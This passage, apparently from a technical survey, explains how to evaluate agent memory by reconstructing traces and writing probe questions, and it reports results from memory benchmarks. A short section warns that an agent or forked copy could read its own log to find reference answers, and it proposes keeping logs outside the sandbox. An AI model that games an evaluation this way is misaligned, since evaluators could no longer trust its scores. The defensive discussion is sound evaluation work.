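On Linux, tracing tools can log each program that starts and each file it opens, writes or deletes, whichever agent or script was responsible. But traffic to the model's provider is normally encrypted, so the log doesn't contain the model's context, and it never includes tools that run on the provider's servers. The log also doesn't mark the agent's steps, so evaluators have to match programs to tool calls by time or by parent process. This is difficult when a server that the agent started at step 12 is still writing files at step 31. A log entry for a write often leaves out what the file contained afterwards.

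A snapshot of the workspace after each tool call preserves file contents, so it shows what the parser contained at step 31, but not which program put it there. It misses any file that a command created and deleted between two snapshots, and anything outside the chosen folders, such as a system-wide package or a row in a remote database. Snapshots made with the version-control program Git also skip, by default, files the project tells Git to ignore, which often include build output and local settings.

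A harness log with a snapshot after each tool call is enough for most probe questions about coding runs. Operating-system tracing is worth adding when a question is about which program changed a file, or when several agents share a workspace.

Whichever of these an evaluator uses, the original record should stay unaltered. Jarmak recommends keeping a source record that only grows and storing any extracted facts separately, with pointers back to it. If someone overwrites the record, nobody can restore the lost material from it. In Saha's data, for example, one program counted five insertions of notes into a run, while another program's log showed six. The extra one probably came from a test before launch, but nobody can check because the second log no longer exists.

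### Rebuilding file state without snapshots

Many traces don't include snapshots, so evaluators have to reconstruct the file contents from the log. They start from a known version of the project and apply the recorded changes in order. If the agent's editing tool logs the exact text it removed and inserted, evaluators can use those edits to work out what the parser contained at step 31. Whenever the agent reads a file, the output shows the contents at that moment, which evaluators can use to confirm or correct the reconstruction.

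Reconstructing files from shell commands is uncertain because a command's text often doesn't show which files it changes. A command can replace a word in every file that matches a pattern, restore an older version from the project's history, or run a script that isn't in the log. Its effect may also depend on the files that the evaluator is trying to reconstruct, so an early mistake can cause later ones.

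A main agent may hand part of a task to a sub-agent and receive only a final report. If the trace covers only the main agent, the sub-agent's edits remain unknown until someone reads the files. If both agents edit the same folder at the same time, two complete logs are enough to work out the final contents only if their timestamps are precise enough to put the writes in order.

Mehrotra and colleagues attempted this kind of reconstruction on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks. They parsed the shell commands in 178 recorded trials into reads and writes of successive file versions to estimate how much file state later steps relied on. They could use 166 of the trials; the other 12 had fewer than three tool turns.

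The 93 per cent figure is the share of trials long enough to analyse. It does not measure how many of the reconstructed file histories were correct, and Mehrotra and colleagues describe their extraction of file paths as approximate. The parser also has many files to follow. The number of files in a state that a later step used peaked at 22.5 in the median run, and at about 131 or more in a tenth of the runs.

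### Testing a reconstruction by replay

Evaluators can test a reconstruction of an agent's starting environment by running the recorded commands in it and comparing the results with the recorded ones. *Trace2Eval* (Shi, Jie and colleagues, 2026) did this to turn real sessions between users and coding agents into new benchmark tasks. The tasks required the files and software as they were before the agent started, but the traces contained no complete snapshots.

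To rebuild an agent's starting environment from a trace, one system first collects all the file contents that appear in the trace, except for files the agent created during the session. It fills the gaps by downloading public material, such as datasets, or by having a model write contents that fit the visible parts. It keeps the observed text exactly as it was and marks the rest as inferred. The system uses the order of events to determine which software to install. A package that worked before any command installed it belongs in the starting environment, while a package the agent installed at step 20, for example, must be missing until then.

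The system then runs the recorded tool calls in order. A judge compares each result with the original and gives it a score mₜ from 0 to 1. The replay score is the average over the n calls that the judge scored:

replay score = (1/n) Σ mₜ.

Low scores indicate faulty files or packages. The system repairs these and replays the session, typically for up to three rounds, before a person reviews the result.

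Human reviewers accepted 38 of 46 rebuilt workspaces, or 83 per cent. The sample is small, so the 95 per cent interval is wide, from 69 to 91 per cent. In a separate set of 143 sessions, the system rebuilt and scored 132 environments. Their mean replay score was 0.9175, and 119 of them scored at least 0.8. Among environments scored both before and after repairs, the mean was 0.8192 before the repairs and higher afterwards.

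More repair did not always help. Environments that scored at least 0.95 after a simple fix for startup errors averaged 0.99 at that stage, but 0.93 after the full procedure. Part of the drop may be chance, because Shi and colleagues grouped the environments by their first score, and unusually high scores tend to fall on a second measurement.

A high replay score does not prove what a particular file contained. A run of 50 calls can score 0.98 with one call completely wrong, and that call may be the test run that a question is about. Replay also can't check a file that none of the recorded calls used. Taking reference answers only from observed contents is safer, and this is possible because inferred text is marked.

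He and colleagues ran a narrower test of whether the same action gives the same result each time. In each of their 499 episodes, an agent had to find which files in a software project a reported problem concerned. Each episode started from a fixed snapshot of the project in a pinned environment. Pinning generally means fixing software versions and, where possible, other things that vary between runs, such as random seeds and network responses. He and colleagues re-executed 100 actions three times each, and every result matched. None of the runs involved compaction either, so both of the team's conditions for using the log were met.

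This let them create checkpoints after the fact. They cut the log at a chosen step, rebuilt the context from the earlier entries and let the agent continue, without modifying the agent. They did this at 190 points in 38 episodes. An evaluator could use the same method to question a fork of a run that had no saved checkpoint.

The perfect replay result has limits. With no mismatches in 100 actions, the true mismatch rate could still be as high as about 3 per cent. Even at 1 per cent, about two in five runs of 50 actions would contain at least one mismatch. Finding the right files also mostly involves searching and reading, which are easier to repeat than building software or using a live website.

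### When recording affects the run

Recording can use up part of an agent's time limit. If the harness spends two seconds hashing a large workspace after each of 300 tool calls, the run loses ten minutes, and an agent with a one-hour limit might have no time for its last round of tests. The evaluator can stop the clock during each recording or record in the background. But a background snapshot can mix old and new contents if programs are still writing to the files.

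The way a recorder collects output can also change the output. Many programs leave out colours or progress bars when they are writing to another program instead of a terminal. A recorder may also limit the size of the output. If the limit applies only to the stored copy, the agent saw more than the trace shows, and a correct answer may look made up. If it also applies to the text the agent receives, the agent loses information it would have had without the recorder.

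It isn't clear how much harm missing text does. Mehrotra and colleagues studied OpenHands runs in which a clipped view had hidden a line that the reference fix changes. The agents solved 48.5 per cent of the tasks when the line appeared again before their first edit to the file, and 35.8 per cent when it did not. The gap disappeared once the researchers accounted for differences between the tasks.

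If an agent can read the log, it may use it in its work. The log turns up in file listings and searches, and after a compaction the agent can use it to look up what it has lost. In one of Saha's experiments, an agent that had gone through many compactions searched its harness's saved session files for facts no longer in its context. Correct answers about those facts would then reflect a lookup, not the agent's context.

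A readable log causes a second problem, because a fork could look up the reference answers in it when the evaluator asks questions. Storing the log outside the sandbox, where neither the agent nor its forks can read it, solves both problems. A²E, the engine by Wang and colleagues, sends its records to a central server, and evaluators use them there without access to the running task.

### Secrets and personal data

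A complete trace includes whatever the agent came across, such as passwords in configuration files, access keys in command output, and customers' names and messages. Storing the exact context at every model call creates more copies of this data, because each request repeats earlier text. A key that the agent printed at step 5 may appear in every stored context until the next compaction.

Removing sensitive text can also remove reference answers. If a program replaces every email address with the same placeholder, nobody can tell which of two customers the agent contacted. Giving each address its own placeholder throughout the trace preserves the distinction. Automatic filters find keys in a standard format more reliably than personal details in ordinary prose, so a person should check a trace before anyone shares it. Plain hashes of short items, such as phone numbers, offer little protection,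 because an outsider can hash every possible number and look for a match.

Privacy also limits which sessions evaluators can reconstruct. Shi and colleagues began with about 20,000 sessions already stripped of sensitive data. They then excluded tasks that lacked essential private inputs or needed logins or internal systems they could not reproduce. Findings from the remaining sessions may not carry over to agents that work in private accounts.

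Probe questions create more copies of the data. The reference answer to "Which customer did the agent email at step 12?" is a customer's name, which stays in the question set after someone deletes the trace. If the evaluator stores each question with a pointer to its evidence, they can find and delete that copy too.

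## Turning the record into narrow questions

Once the commands, outputs and file contents are on record, the evaluator has to pick out facts worth asking about and word each question so that the trace allows only one answer. A short invented run makes the procedure easier to follow. An agent has to repair a program that downloads weather data, because some of the program's tests fail. The trace includes these entries:

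| Step | What the agent did | What the trace shows |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Read the whole settings file | The timeout is 30 seconds |
| 12 | Ran the tests | 3 failures |
| 15 | Edited the settings file | The timeout goes from 30 to 60 |
| 16 | Ran the tests | 1 failure |
| 18 | Read the whole settings file again | The timeout is 60 |
| 19 | Edited the settings file | The timeout goes from 60 to 45 |
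| 20 | Ran the tests | All 44 tests pass |

### Splitting the trace into dated facts

A single log entry often contains several facts. The entry for step 15 shows that the agent edited the settings file, that the old timeout was 30 seconds and that the new one was 60. The evaluator separates these facts, because a record that combines them tends to produce a question about two things at once. A program can split entries that have a regular form. TraceProbe, the tool by Shu and colleagues, does this. A person or a language model has to split free text, such as an agent's remark about a failed test.

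Each fact then gets a pointer to its evidence and a period during which it is true. "The first test run reported three failures" describes an event, so it stays true for the rest of the run. "The timeout is 60 seconds" describes a state, which is true from step 15 until the edit at step 19.

Some of these periods have clearer start and end points than others. The timeout is known at every step, provided that no unlogged command changed the file. The number of failing tests is known only at the steps where the agent runs the tests. It fell from three to one between steps 12 and 16, so the record has no answer to "How many tests would have failed at step 14?"

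The pointer may have to name several steps. For each question about a simulated run, AMA-Bench stores the smallest set of steps that contains all the evidence for the answer. For "The timeout was 60 seconds when one test failed", that set could be steps 15 and 16. Answering a narrow question can therefore still require combining information. Zhao and colleagues examined 720 of AMA-Bench's questions about real runs and found that 72.2 per cent needed evidence from more than one place, with an average of 3.38 pieces per question.

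### Choosing which facts to ask about

A run of several hundred steps contains more facts than an evaluator would want to ask about, and how the evaluator selects them determines what the score means. A random sample estimates how much of the whole record the answerer knows. It is usually more useful to test knowledge of the important facts, but that depends on somebody's judgement of importance. In CTXGAP, the model that extracts the facts also rates their importance from 1 to 3, and only facts rated 2 or 3 can become questions. A 3 means that a user who lacked the fact might give different instructions or reach a different judgement. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that no human validated these ratings.

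The facts should also come from all parts of the run, since an agent is more likely to have recent steps in its context. The evidence in the AMA-Bench sample was spread fairly evenly, with 21.4 per cent from the first fifth of the run, 62.9 per cent from the middle three fifths and 15.7 per cent from the last fifth.

Questions about facts that changed during the run are especially informative. If the timeout changed, an agent with outdated information will give a different value from an up-to-date one, but both would give the same name for the program if that never changed.

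### Wording, reference answer and cut-off

A question about something that changes has to identify a time. For example, a question about the timeout has a single answer only if the timeout is the same after every step that the question's wording could refer to.

The question "What was the timeout when the test run reported failures?" fails this condition because T contains steps 12 and 16, and v(12) is 30 while v(16) is 60. Changing "failures" to "exactly one failure" leaves only step 16 in T, so the answer is 60. A step number would be just as exact, but many agents never see their step numbers, so events from the run are usually better time markers.

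Next the evaluator sets the reference answer, including its unit and the variants that count as correct. If the question asks for seconds, "60 seconds", "60" and "one minute" should all pass. The wording of a reference affects grades on single questions much more than totals. Xu and colleagues reworded the reference answers to 300 questions and graded the same replies again. The grade changed for 18.3 per cent of the questions when readers had seen only the agent's reports, and for 11.7 per cent when they had seen the full context, but the average difference between the two conditions hardly changed.

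The last decision is the cut-off, the final step shown to the answerer. The answer to "What is the timeout now?" is 60 with a cut-off after step 16 and 45 with a cut-off after step 20. The evaluator has to store the cut-off with the question, because the reference answer is correct only for that cut-off.

Moving the cut-off also changes how old a fact is when the question is asked. *MemTrace* (Long, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested memory systems for chat assistants by cutting each user's history at eight points and asking about the same facts again. It defines a fact's age as the number of sessions since the fact first appeared. This can overstate how long ago the answerer last saw the fact. For example, if age is counted in steps instead of sessions, the 60-second timeout is five steps old at step 20, even though the agent saw it again at step 18.

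### Three sound questions and four bad ones

With the cut-off after step 20, the weather run supports these three questions, among others:

1. "What was the timeout, in seconds, when the tests reported exactly one failure?" The answer is 60. An answerer that knows only the final state of the file would say 45.
2. "How many failures did the first test run report?" The answer is 3. The finished files contain no sign of it, so the answer has to come from the log or from something that preserved it.
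3. "Which values did the timeout have during the run, from first to last?" The answer is 30, 60, 45. The whole sequence counts as one answer, and a reply with the right numbers in the wrong order is wrong.

The next four questions look similar, but an evaluator should reject them.

"How many tests failed?" is ambiguous because the answer is 3, 1 or 0 depending on the test run. Naming the run in the question removes the ambiguity.

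"Did all the tests pass in the end?" is guessable. Someone who has read only the task description would probably say yes, since agents often continue until the tests pass. "How many tests passed in the last run?" is better, because few people would guess the answer, 44.

"Was 45 seconds a sensible timeout?" is evaluative. Engineers could disagree about it after reading the same trace.

The question "Why did the agent lower the timeout from 60 to 45?" is about a motive that the trace doesn't record. A language model that writes this question may also invent a reference answer, for example that the agent wanted the program to fail faster. The judge would then mark down the correct answer, that the reason is unknown.

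Questions about causes are risky for a similar reason. The last failure disappeared after the agent lowered the timeout, but a test that depends on a remote server can fail once and pass the next time by chance, so the change may not have been the cause. "What did the agent change between the run with one failure and the run with none?" can be answered from the trace because it is only about the order of events. Causal questions are safer in a simulated world, where the rules are known. One of AMA-Bench's four question categories covers causal inference, including whether the conditions for an action were met. The other three cover recall, changes of state and condensing the key information from a long record.

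### Rules and language models as question writers

A program can write the questions if the state of the run is available in structured form. Zhao and colleagues did this in BabyAI and TextWorld, two simulated environments whose software tracks the full state at every step. Their program takes the answers from that state, so it can produce questions for runs of any length. For 208 real runs, which included web browsing and software repair, they had only the logs. People with research experience in agents therefore wrote 12 questions for each run, and a second person checked them. This gave 2,496 questions, but adding runs would take more expert time.

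Language models can write these questions at a larger scale. *TRAJLONG* (Peng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that uses models to write some questions and rules to write others. The questions and their worked answers are training data for mid-training, a stage between a language model's general pretraining and its final tuning.

For questions that combine several sources, TrajLong collects the files, documents and command outputs that belong to one task in a run. Gemini-3.5-Flash writes a question, a reference answer and a list of the supporting evidence, which must come from at least two sources. Up to two rounds of revision then make the question depend on more of the evidence. A final revision removes wording that reveals where to look. A second model, DeepSeek-v4-pro, answers the question from the whole collection without seeing the reference answer. Peng and colleagues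 keep the question if the two answers agree and the solution is consistent.

The two methods have different strengths.

| | Rules that compute answers from logged state | Language models that write from excerpts |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | High if the log is complete and the rule fits its format | Variable, so each answer needs checking against the trace |
| Coverage | Only the kinds of fact that the programmer planned for | Anything in the text, including remarks and links between files |
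| Typical errors | Missed changes and misread formats, repeated across many questions | Missing time markers, several facts in one question, duplicates, invented reasons |

One of TrajLong's model-written questions shows the advantage in coverage. It asks which screen a phone app opens when a user with the role "designer" logs in. One file defines an administrator as a user whose role is "admin", and another sends everyone else to the workers' home screen. A rule that follows one file at a time would not connect the two. But the answer depends on the code and not on what happened during the run, so a model could answer the question by reading the code for the first time. This is a weakness for an evaluator who wants to know what an agent remembers about its run.

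Rules fail when the log does not have the form their programmer expected. For example, if the test suite crashes before it prints a summary, a rule that counts reported failures may record zero, and it will repeat the mistake in every run with such a crash. But the mistake is easy to correct once somebody notices it, because one repair fixes all the affected questions.

A model's errors are more varied. If its excerpt contains only steps 15 and 16, it may write "What did the agent change the timeout to?" with the answer 60, because the excerpt leaves out the second change. Time references are often faulty even without excerpts. Long and colleagues, who adapted their questions from an existing dataset, found faulty time references in 38.74 per cent of the drafts before correction and 1.42 per cent afterwards.

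A question can also be linked to the wrong evidence. In one CTXGAP run, 87 generated questions carried the identifier of a fact from a different category. The questions and answers could still be correct, but anyone who followed the identifier would have checked them against the wrong fact.

An evaluator can combine the two methods by having a program compute the reference answer and a model vary the wording. TrajLong does this for its questions about files. It words them using templates and a model's paraphrases, but keeps the file, the moment, the way of counting operations and the answer format fixed.

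### TrajLong's two kinds of file question

TrajLong computes the answers to questions about files by applying the agent's successful edits, in order, to a complete copy of each file. If an edit doesn't fit the rebuilt text, or it's unclear from the log whether the edit succeeded, the program stops there and resumes from the next complete copy.

A Snapshot question asks for the complete content of a file just before or just after a particular edit, at the end of the known history, or as it would be if the last few edits were undone. For the weather program, one such question is "Give the complete settings file immediately after its first successful edit." The answerer has to apply the edit from step 15 to the file from step 10 and keep every other line unchanged.

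A Provenance question asks which operation introduced, removed or last wrote a piece of text. The answer gives the operation's type and number, such as "edit 2". The number counts only successful operations of that type on that file. For text that was there from the start, the answer is "anchor" with the number 0. To compute the answers, the program labels each stretch of text with the operation that wrote it and keeps the label until another operation overwrites the text.

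In an example from Peng and colleagues, a user wanted larger text in an app. The agent's first edit to a style sheet added two font-size settings, and its second edit used one of them elsewhere in the file. The settings came from the first edit, so an answerer that names the latest edit is wrong. In the weather run, naming the latest edit would be correct because that edit wrote the final timeout, so that run would be a poor test of whether an answerer can trace a value to its origin.

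A Snapshot question would be too easy if the answerer could copy the file from a later read. TrajLong prevents this by ending the context just before the next successful read of that file, even a partial one. In the weather run, the agent reads the settings file again at step 18, so the context for the Snapshot question ends after step 17. If the agent never reads the file again, the context includes the whole run.

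The cut-off matters for a Snapshot question because the answerer has to combine several entries. It matters less for a question about a single value, such as the new timeout, because the entry for step 15 already shows the number and an answerer can copy it wherever the context ends.

TrajLong places several questions and their answers after the same context, so one answer could reveal another. For example, the settings file is the same "immediately after the first edit" and "immediately before the second edit", so TrajLong keeps only one question for each such state. It puts Provenance questions before Snapshot questions about the same file and arranges the Snapshot questions in chronological order. It also rejects combinations in which a complete file from an earlier answer would directly reveal a later answer.

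TrajLong produces training data, but the same construction works for evaluation because the reference answers come from the replayed log rather than a model's judgment. An evaluator can save a checkpoint after step 17 and ask a fork from that point the Snapshot question. The rules about combining questions matter only if several questions share one fork. In that case, a wrong answer to an early question may also mislead the agent on a later one. Training avoids this problem because the text supplies the correct answers.

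TrajLong's filter for file questions also needs to change for evaluation. TrajLong keeps a file question only if DeepSeek-v4-pro answers it correctly, because the training data needs correct worked solutions. In an evaluation, this filter would remove the questions that are hardest for such models and leave a set that is too easy.

A similarity score alone is also too lenient for grading. For Snapshot answers, Peng and colleagues require both a match with the reference after normalisation and a character similarity of at least 0.99. The similarity threshold alone would accept a 5,000-character settings file with a timeout of 30 instead of 60. Only one character is wrong, so the similarity is 0.9998, but that character is in the only change the question was about. An evaluator could require an exact match or grade the changed lines separately.

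### Seven kinds of question

The weather run can provide an example of each kind of question an evaluator is likely to need. The cut-off in the table is again after step 20.

| Kind | Example | Reference answer |
|---|---|---|
| Current state | What is the timeout now? | 45 seconds |
| Earlier state | What was the timeout when the tests reported exactly one failure? | 60 seconds |
| Order of changes | Which values did the timeout have, from first to last? | 30, 60, 45 |
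| Origin | Which successful edit of the settings file wrote the present timeout? | The second |
| Failed attempts | How many test runs reported at least one failure? | Two |
| Fact that never occurred | What new value did the agent give the retry limit? | It never changed the retry limit |
| False premise | How many tests still failed after the agent raised the timeout to 90? | It never raised the timeout to 90; it raised it to 60, and one test still failed |

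Questions about the current state are the easiest to check but often the least informative, because the agent may be able to answer them by reopening a file. Files seldom preserve failed attempts, so questions about those attempts depend more on the log. TrajLong's file questions don't cover failed attempts because its count leaves out unsuccessful operations. To test whether an agent remembers what it has already tried, an evaluator has to extract the failed attempts separately.

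In MemTrace, Long and colleagues ask about each of 635 facts in several of these forms, covering its current state, an earlier state and how it changed over time. This design carries over to commands and files, but the scores may not, because the facts are about users, such as a person's job, and come from conversations.

The results suggest that questions about change test something that questions about current or earlier states don't. At the two latest cut-offs, a retrieval system called HippoRAG-v2 had the highest scores of the 13 systems on questions about current states (45.4 per cent) and earlier states (50.9 per cent). On questions about change it scored only 13.4 per cent, and the best system scored 19.8 per cent.

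Some of this drop is expected, because an answer about change has to contain at least two states. If success on the two simpler forms were independent, HippoRAG-v2 would get both right for about 23 per cent of facts (0.454 × 0.509). Its actual score is well below that. This comparison is rough, since some facts change more than once and the judge may grade longer answers more strictly. Still, correct answers about single values don't show that the answerer can also give their order.

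### Absent facts and false premises

MemTrace also separates two kinds of question that many tests would treat alike. A boundary question asks about something the user never mentioned, and the answerer should say it doesn't have that information. A conflict question assumes something that the history contradicts, and the answerer should correct the false assumption. The benchmark has 100 underlying items of each kind.

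Some systems handled one kind of question well and the other badly. Mem0, which stores short facts from past conversations, declined to answer 99.3 per cent of the boundary questions but corrected the false premise in only 14.6 per cent of the conflict questions. It rarely invented an answer to the conflict questions, but declined to answer 82.5 per cent of them, as if the history contained nothing relevant. A test that counted every refusal as safe would have rated Mem0 highly on both kinds.

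The model that writes the final answer accounts for much of this result. Mem0 passed its stored facts to gpt-4o-mini. When Long and colleagues replaced that model with Gemini-3-Flash, the share of corrected premises rose from 14.6 to 59.8 per cent. The same replacement lowered HippoRAG-v2's score from 80.2 to 69.9 per cent. The scores therefore measure the combination of memory system and answering model.

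The reference answer is harder to establish when a question asks about something the agent did not do. One log entry can show that the agent set the timeout to 60, but showing that it never changed the retry limit requires a complete record. Comparing the settings file before and after the run can rule out a lasting change, but the agent might have changed the limit for one test and then restored it. If the log has gaps, it is safer to ask about an action that would have been recorded, such as sending a message through a tool that logs every call.

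In a false-premise question, the premise has to contradict something definite in the trace, as a timeout of 90 contradicts the recorded 30, 60 and 45. If the premise is only unsupported, the question is about an absent fact. The evaluator should also put false-premise questions only to forks or separate readers.

Questions about absent facts and questions with false premises work only when mixed with ordinary questions. An answerer that always declined would score 100 per cent on a set containing only questions about absent facts. If the false premises all had a recognisable style, an answerer could learn to object to that style without consulting the record. Pairing a question that includes "after the agent raised the timeout to 90" with an otherwise identical question about 60 removes that clue. To answer both correctly, the answerer must know which value the agent used.

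## Testing memory systems and compressed contexts

To test a memory system or a compaction method, an evaluator can give it the trace of a finished run and ask a reader to answer probe questions from what it retains. A wrong answer can come from either the memory system or the reader, which may misread the text it receives.

### The fixed-trajectory design

A memory system first processes the whole trajectory h and builds a store m, such as a set of summaries, a database of short facts or a graph. When a question q arrives, the system retrieves a text c from the store. The reader F then answers from q and c alone:

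m = Build(h), c = Retrieve(m, q), answer = F(q, c).

With compaction, m is the shortened context and c is the same text for every question. The evaluator keeps the trajectory, questions and reader fixed and changes only how the system builds and searches its store. In a live comparison, two agents with different memory systems would soon take different actions, so a question about one run might make no sense for the other.

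Because every system answers the same questions, an evaluator can compare two systems by counting the questions that only one of them got right. In *When Agent Memory Needs to Compute*, Yang, Xue and colleagues (2026) compared two versions of their memory system on 2,496 questions. The newer version got 79 questions right that the older one got wrong, and the reverse happened 63 times. The net gain is 16 questions, or 0.6 percentage points, with a standard error of about √(79 + 63)/2,496, or 0.5 points, so it could easily be chance even with this paired comparison. Testing each version on a separate set of 2,496 questions would have given a standard error of about 1.3 points. Both standard errors treat the questions as independent, which is optimistic because 12 questions share each run.

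The memory store doesn't change once the system has built it, so the questions can run in any order or in parallel. In TextWorld, Zhao and colleagues found that answering a question with the trajectory in the context took 1.4 seconds on average, while a live task took 2,176 seconds because the agent had to work through 80 to 100 steps one after another.

In this design, the memory never affects the run. In the weather run, an agent that forgot it had already raised the timeout might raise it again, which would leave its memory with a longer and more confusing history to store. It might also notice the gap and reopen the settings file. Neither can happen in a fixed trajectory, so the score can understate or exaggerate the harm of forgetting. Tests in which the agent continues its task after compaction avoid this problem, but the memory systems no longer receive identical histories. Freezing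 the store also disables features of some systems. MemoryBank, for example, normally strengthens a memory each time it retrieves it.

### AMA-Bench

AMA-Bench applies the design to 2,496 questions about 208 real runs and 1,200 questions about simulated ones. The real runs come from six domains:

- 51 runs in which an agent turns plain-language requests into database queries (text-to-SQL);
- 36 runs of software repair;
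- 31 runs of tasks on websites;
- 30 runs of games;
- 30 runs of household tasks in a text-based simulator;
- 30 runs of open-ended questions that require tools.

Text-to-SQL runs average about 6,000 tokens, and runs on open-ended questions average about 289,000. The longest run is close to a million tokens. Various agents produced the runs, using models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, so the benchmark measures what a reader can recover from a run rather than what information the original agent had.

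The benchmark has 839 questions about recall, 596 about causal inference, 647 about changes of state and 414 about condensing information (state abstraction). One question from BabyAI asks which object is no longer visible after the agent moves at step 1. Finding the answer, a purple box, requires comparing two lists of visible objects. People wrote and cross-checked the questions about real runs, and a program derived the synthetic ones from the simulator's state. The synthetic questions are split evenly among five trajectory lengths, from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens. Zhao and colleagues lengthen the synthetic runs by enlarging the map or adding subgoals, and they can also insert random moves or make the observations wordier.

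All the questions are open-ended. Each system reads the full trajectory once, then uses its frozen store to answer each question separately. A judge marks each answer right or wrong. The table gives the percentage of answers about real runs that were correct.

| Reader and source of its context | Recall | Causal inference | State updating | State abstraction | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, trajectory in context | 77.4 | 80.5 | 65.6 | 60.4 | 72.3 |
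| Qwen3-32B, trajectory in context | 61.5 | 51.8 | 49.0 | 36.6 | 51.8 |
| Qwen3-32B, AMA-Agent | 62.4 | 61.5 | 53.1 | 47.2 | 57.2 |
| Qwen3-32B, MemoRAG | 47.1 | 55.0 | 42.6 | 36.6 | 46.1 |
| Qwen3-32B, BM25 search | 33.0 | 42.6 | 34.5 | 25.0 | 34.4 |
| Qwen3-32B, Mem0 | 20.1 | 26.5 | 21.0 | 15.2 | 21.0 |

AMA-Agent is the benchmark team's own system. It builds a graph that links states to the actions that caused them, and retrieves the five entries most similar to the question. If it judges that these are not enough, it follows links in the graph or runs a script over the trajectory. It was the only memory system in the comparison to outperform putting the trajectory in the context.

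To find out where the other systems lost information, Zhao and colleagues used BabyAI, where a program can identify exactly which steps contain the evidence. A reader given those steps in their original form answered 46 per cent of the questions correctly. Accuracy fell to between 27 and 37 per cent when the reader received each memory system's version of the same steps, and to between 20 and 26 per cent when the systems had to find the evidence themselves. Nearly all of MemoryBank's drop came from rewriting the steps (46 to 27, then 26), while HippoRAG2 lost more in retrieval (46 to 37, then 21). Even with the original steps and no memory system involved, the reader answered more than half the questions incorrectly.

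Memory systems designed for conversations can fail badly on logs. Mem0's extraction step produced four facts from a few sentences about a software engineer, including his dog's name, but none from 15 steps of a household run.

Later scores are higher. On AMA-Bench's *Leaderboard* in late June 2026, a system called HybridFocus led with 62.5 per cent, followed by AMA-Agent with 56.9 per cent. Putting the trajectory in the reader's context scored 51.4 per cent. All three results used Qwen3-32B as the reader. Entrants upload their answers and the organisers' judge regrades them, but this does not verify how a system produced them.

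In August, *MESA* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reported 65.1 per cent with the same reader. The system stores each run in five forms, including a summary and a graph, and learns which to consult for each question. Its selection rules can use the benchmark's label for the question type, which a memory system in ordinary use wouldn't have.

In October, Yang and colleagues reported that their system, TallyMem, scored 71.1 per cent with Qwen3-32B and 79.2 per cent with the larger gpt-oss-120b. TallyMem keeps the trajectory word for word and chooses which steps to show only when a question arrives. For counting questions, a model specifies what to count and a program counts it. Some of the 2,496 questions are about runs the team used during development, so the scores may be slightly inflated.

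### Full context, no context and plain search

A score of 57 per cent is hard to interpret without three controls, all run with the same reader and the same questions. The full-context control gives the reader the whole trajectory, which shows how well it answers when nothing is missing. The no-context control gives it only the question, which shows how much it can guess. The third control gives it passages retrieved from the unaltered trace by a plain search, usually BM25, a standard method that ranks passages by the words they share with the question and gives rare words more weight. If a memory system can't beat BM25, its extra processing hasn't improved accuracy over plain search.

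Geng, Wang and Yuan (2026) ran all three on AMA-Bench in *Compact-Memory LLM Agents via Online Max-Member Clustering and Atom-Aware Packing*. The table shows their results alongside those of other experiments on the real runs, as percentages of correct answers.

| Experiment and reader | No context | BM25 search | Full context | Team's own system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues, Qwen3-32B | not reported | 34.4 | 51.8 | 57.2 |
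| Zhao, Chen and colleagues, Qwen3-32B | not reported | 38.5 | 52.6 | 65.1 |
| Zhao, Chen and colleagues, Gemma-4-31B | not reported | 28.3 | 62.5 | 69.4 |
| Yang and colleagues, Qwen3-32B | not reported | 46.1 | 65.0 | 71.1 |
| Geng and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini | 16.9 | 35.7 | 37.3 | 31.1 |

Scores are comparable only within a row. The same model, with the trajectory in its context, scored 51.8 per cent in one laboratory and 65.0 in another. AMA-Agent scored 57.2 per cent in its designers' tests but 75.3 in *LLM Agents Are Latent Context Managers* (2026), where BM25 also rose to 57.5. TallyMem's published score is 14 points higher than AMA-Agent's, but in its own experiment it scored only 6 points above full context, about the same margin as AMA-Agent's.

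The "full context" control also often omits part of the run. In the original experiments, Qwen3-32B had a window of 32,768 tokens. When a run didn't fit, Zhao and colleagues kept its beginning and end and cut the middle, where most of the evidence lies. A memory system can therefore beat this control just by having access to the text that was cut. Yang and colleagues reported shorter and longer runs separately for five readers. On runs of at most 24,000 tokens, the version of their system without the counting program scored between 2.3 points below and 5.5 points above full context. On longer runs, it scored 8.7 to 15.0 points above. In the experiment by Geng and colleagues, the full-context prompts averaged about 12,500 tokens, while the benchmark's runs average 57,500, so these prompts must also have left out a good deal.

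A model can answer wrongly even when it sees the full history, and without a full-context control, an evaluator would attribute such errors to memory. With all 150 steps of one run in view, Qwen3-32B miscounted five of eight types of action. In a controlled test by Yang and colleagues, accuracy on counting questions fell from 100 per cent with 14 events to 80 per cent with 53, though the whole history was visible each time.

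The no-context score matters for a different reason. Without any part of the trajectory, GPT-4o-mini still answered 24.2 per cent of the causal questions correctly, against 12.7 per cent of those about changes of state. Causal questions are apparently easier to guess from general knowledge. If S is a system's score, N the score with no context and F the score with full context, the share of the recoverable information that the system preserves is roughly

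(S − N) / (F − N).

Geng and colleagues describe their system as reaching 83 per cent of full-context quality, which is 31.1 divided by 37.3. Subtracting the guessable part, 16.9, from both scores gives (31.1 − 16.9)/(37.3 − 16.9), or about 70 per cent. The formula fails when truncation has lowered the full-context score, F, because F is then not a real ceiling.

Plain search is a hard control to beat. Nine of the 12 agent memory systems in the original AMA-Bench comparison scored below BM25, a keyword search method. But a fair comparison has to give the answering model the same amount of text from each method. In the experiment by Geng and colleagues, BM25 supplied about 22,600 tokens per question, while their own system used 4,000.

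*Forget Freely, Grep Later* (2026) compares two models trained with reinforcement learning, one that searches a complete log for matching text and one that maintains a summary. On AMA-Bench, they scored within 2.3 points of each other on every type of question, with no statistically significant difference.

### Questions from many runs, and from known bugs

*LongMemEval-V2* (Wu, Ji and colleagues, 2026) tests what an agent could have learned from many runs on the same websites. Experts read the trajectories of web agents and wrote 451 questions about page layouts, the effects of actions, the steps of common tasks, recurring pitfalls and false assumptions about a site. They kept questions that at least two of four leading models could not answer from general knowledge. Each question comes with a history of either 100 or about 500 trajectories, and the larger history contains about 115 million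 tokens. The evidence is in 1.4 of these trajectories on average. The questions are more about a website than about one run, so they fit the definition of a probe question only loosely, but their answers come from the recorded pages.

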